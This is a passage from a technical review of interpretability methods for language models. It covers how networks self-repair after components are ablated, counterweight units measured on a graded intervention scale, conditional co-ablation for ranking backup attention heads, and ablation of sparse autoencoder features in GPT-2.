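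Two other heads normally act against the predicted name, and they do so less when the name movers are removed because there is less to suppress. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair after this removal to these two heads.

Self-repair is common but incomplete. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads in several models. For many heads in later layers, the correct word's score fell by less than the head's direct contribution. They attribute part of this difference to normalization, which rescales the running total and so enlarges the remaining contributions when one disappears.

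Something similar can happen within a single attention head, according to Edin and colleagues in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. This redistribution can make the gradient vanish even for an influential attention score, so self-repair within a head also causes an approximation error.

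### Present before the ablation, or caused by it

When a network compensates for an ablated component, the compensation may already exist in the intact model, or the ablation may create it. The same question arose earlier for words, where the cancellation could be genuine or caused by an artefact. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating connection is always there and that ablation only reveals it.

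They gave four language models of seven to nine billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their signal gradually, on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its original value, at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. They then measured how much a later unit r contributed to the verdict at each level:

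contribution of r = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how the unit's support for the verdict changes with the core's signal. If γ is negative, the support grows as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron's support in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 over the range of levels tested, so the neuron opposed the verdict in the intact model and supported it once the core was sufficiently disturbed. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted the levels in between reasonably well, which is evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change.

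In GPT-2's names task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

The scale also shows why setting an activation to zero can mislead. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 3, so an activation of 0 corresponds to λ = −3. Setting the neuron to zero therefore supplies much stronger evidence for "false" than the false statement does, rather than just removing the evidence for "true", and the later units respond to that stronger evidence.

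These results do not quite contradict Gong and colleagues, who call the backups "dormant". A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the intact model, where λ = 1, and contributes 1 at the midpoint, so its contribution appears only after the intervention even though the connection is permanent. The backups in the names task were not completely dormant, since together they contributed 0.57 before the intervention.

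So the answer can differ between units in the same network. A counterweight that opposes the verdict on the original input is part of a real cancellation. A unit that contributes nothing until the ablation is evidence of how the model behaves after damage, not of how it reached this verdict. Ahmad and colleagues found both kinds among the units they tested. They chose these units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights among them is little evidence about the rest of the network. They also studied only one kind of answer in detail, a single-word answer.

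### Ablating components in groups

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching doesn't isolate the effect of a single component, because the result includes interactions with other components. In the names task, these interactions hide the effects of some components and inflate those of others. Ablating groups of components can expose these interactions.

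Gong and colleagues do this with conditional co-ablation. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of other heads already removed, and rank the candidates by how much the size of their effect grows. In the four-word rule, this method would find "awesome" once "amazing" was missing, because the effect of removing "awesome" would rise from 0 to 1. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all the interaction terms linking it to the removed set, so two runs per candidate capture this sum without testing every combination.

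They compared how well different methods ranked the eight known backups above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.603 and AtP\* scored 0.665, as expected, since both examine only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage averaged 0.40, so the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The scores correlated positively with the measured repair in eleven of twelve tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

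The ranking can also miss a counterweight, because it compares only the size of an effect before and after the removal. If a head's effect goes from −1 to +1, its size has not grown, so its score is zero. Identifying such heads requires showing the signed effects as well.

Removing several components together often does more damage than their individual removals suggest. Removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort sequences. Jointly ablating early-layer components that gradients had overrated did 14 times the damage predicted from the individual results. Both findings indicate that the components back each other up rather than cancel each other out.

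Similarly, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that ablating any one head made no significant difference for most samples. The paper therefore ablates 75% of the heads at a time. When more than half were ablated, the resulting scores needed fewer heads to reach the same faithfulness. Ablating large random subsets has the same advantage when the features are words.

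### Ablating learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also divide activations into learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many features match a recognizable concept, such as a particular name. Researchers can remove a feature by setting its value to zero.

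Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small for the names task, with sixteen possible names. For each name, at least one feature was far more active when that name was the correct answer than when it was the repeated name. Removing one of these features lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing fifteen together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the correct name in 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the network has other ways to reach it.

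The test says less about how the features interact. Each feature belongs to one name, so removing fifteen probably disables only one or two that matter on any given prompt. If the names are equally common, removing ten features that each cost 0.67 on one sixteenth of the prompts should lower the average margin by

10 × 0.67 / 16 = 0.42

The measured drop for ten features was 0.39, so neither redundancy nor cancellation among the ten is needed to explain it. The result shows that most of the information about the name lies elsewhere. Removing random subsets of the about 87 features active on a typical prompt would be a better test for features that offset each other.

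Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores identify the features that matter for the sentiment of film reviews. They trained small classifiers on the features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small and used SHAP and gradient methods to score each feature's contribution to the classifiers' output. They then compared these scores with the effects of changing each feature in GPT-2. For the non-linear classifier, the methods agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their best correlation with the size of the effects in GPT-2 was only 0.28. Some of this gap may arise because the classifier and GPT-2 use different features.

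Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP scored 0.792 at distinguishing the features whose activations had changed from other features, where guessing scores 0.5. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, SHAP scored 0.520, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect, and warn against treating an ablation that has no effect as evidence that no feature is responsible.

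The warning is justified, but this experiment does not show which of the causes listed in the first section explains a missing effect. A follow-up could remove the changed features together, then only those that raise the sentiment score, then only those that lower it.
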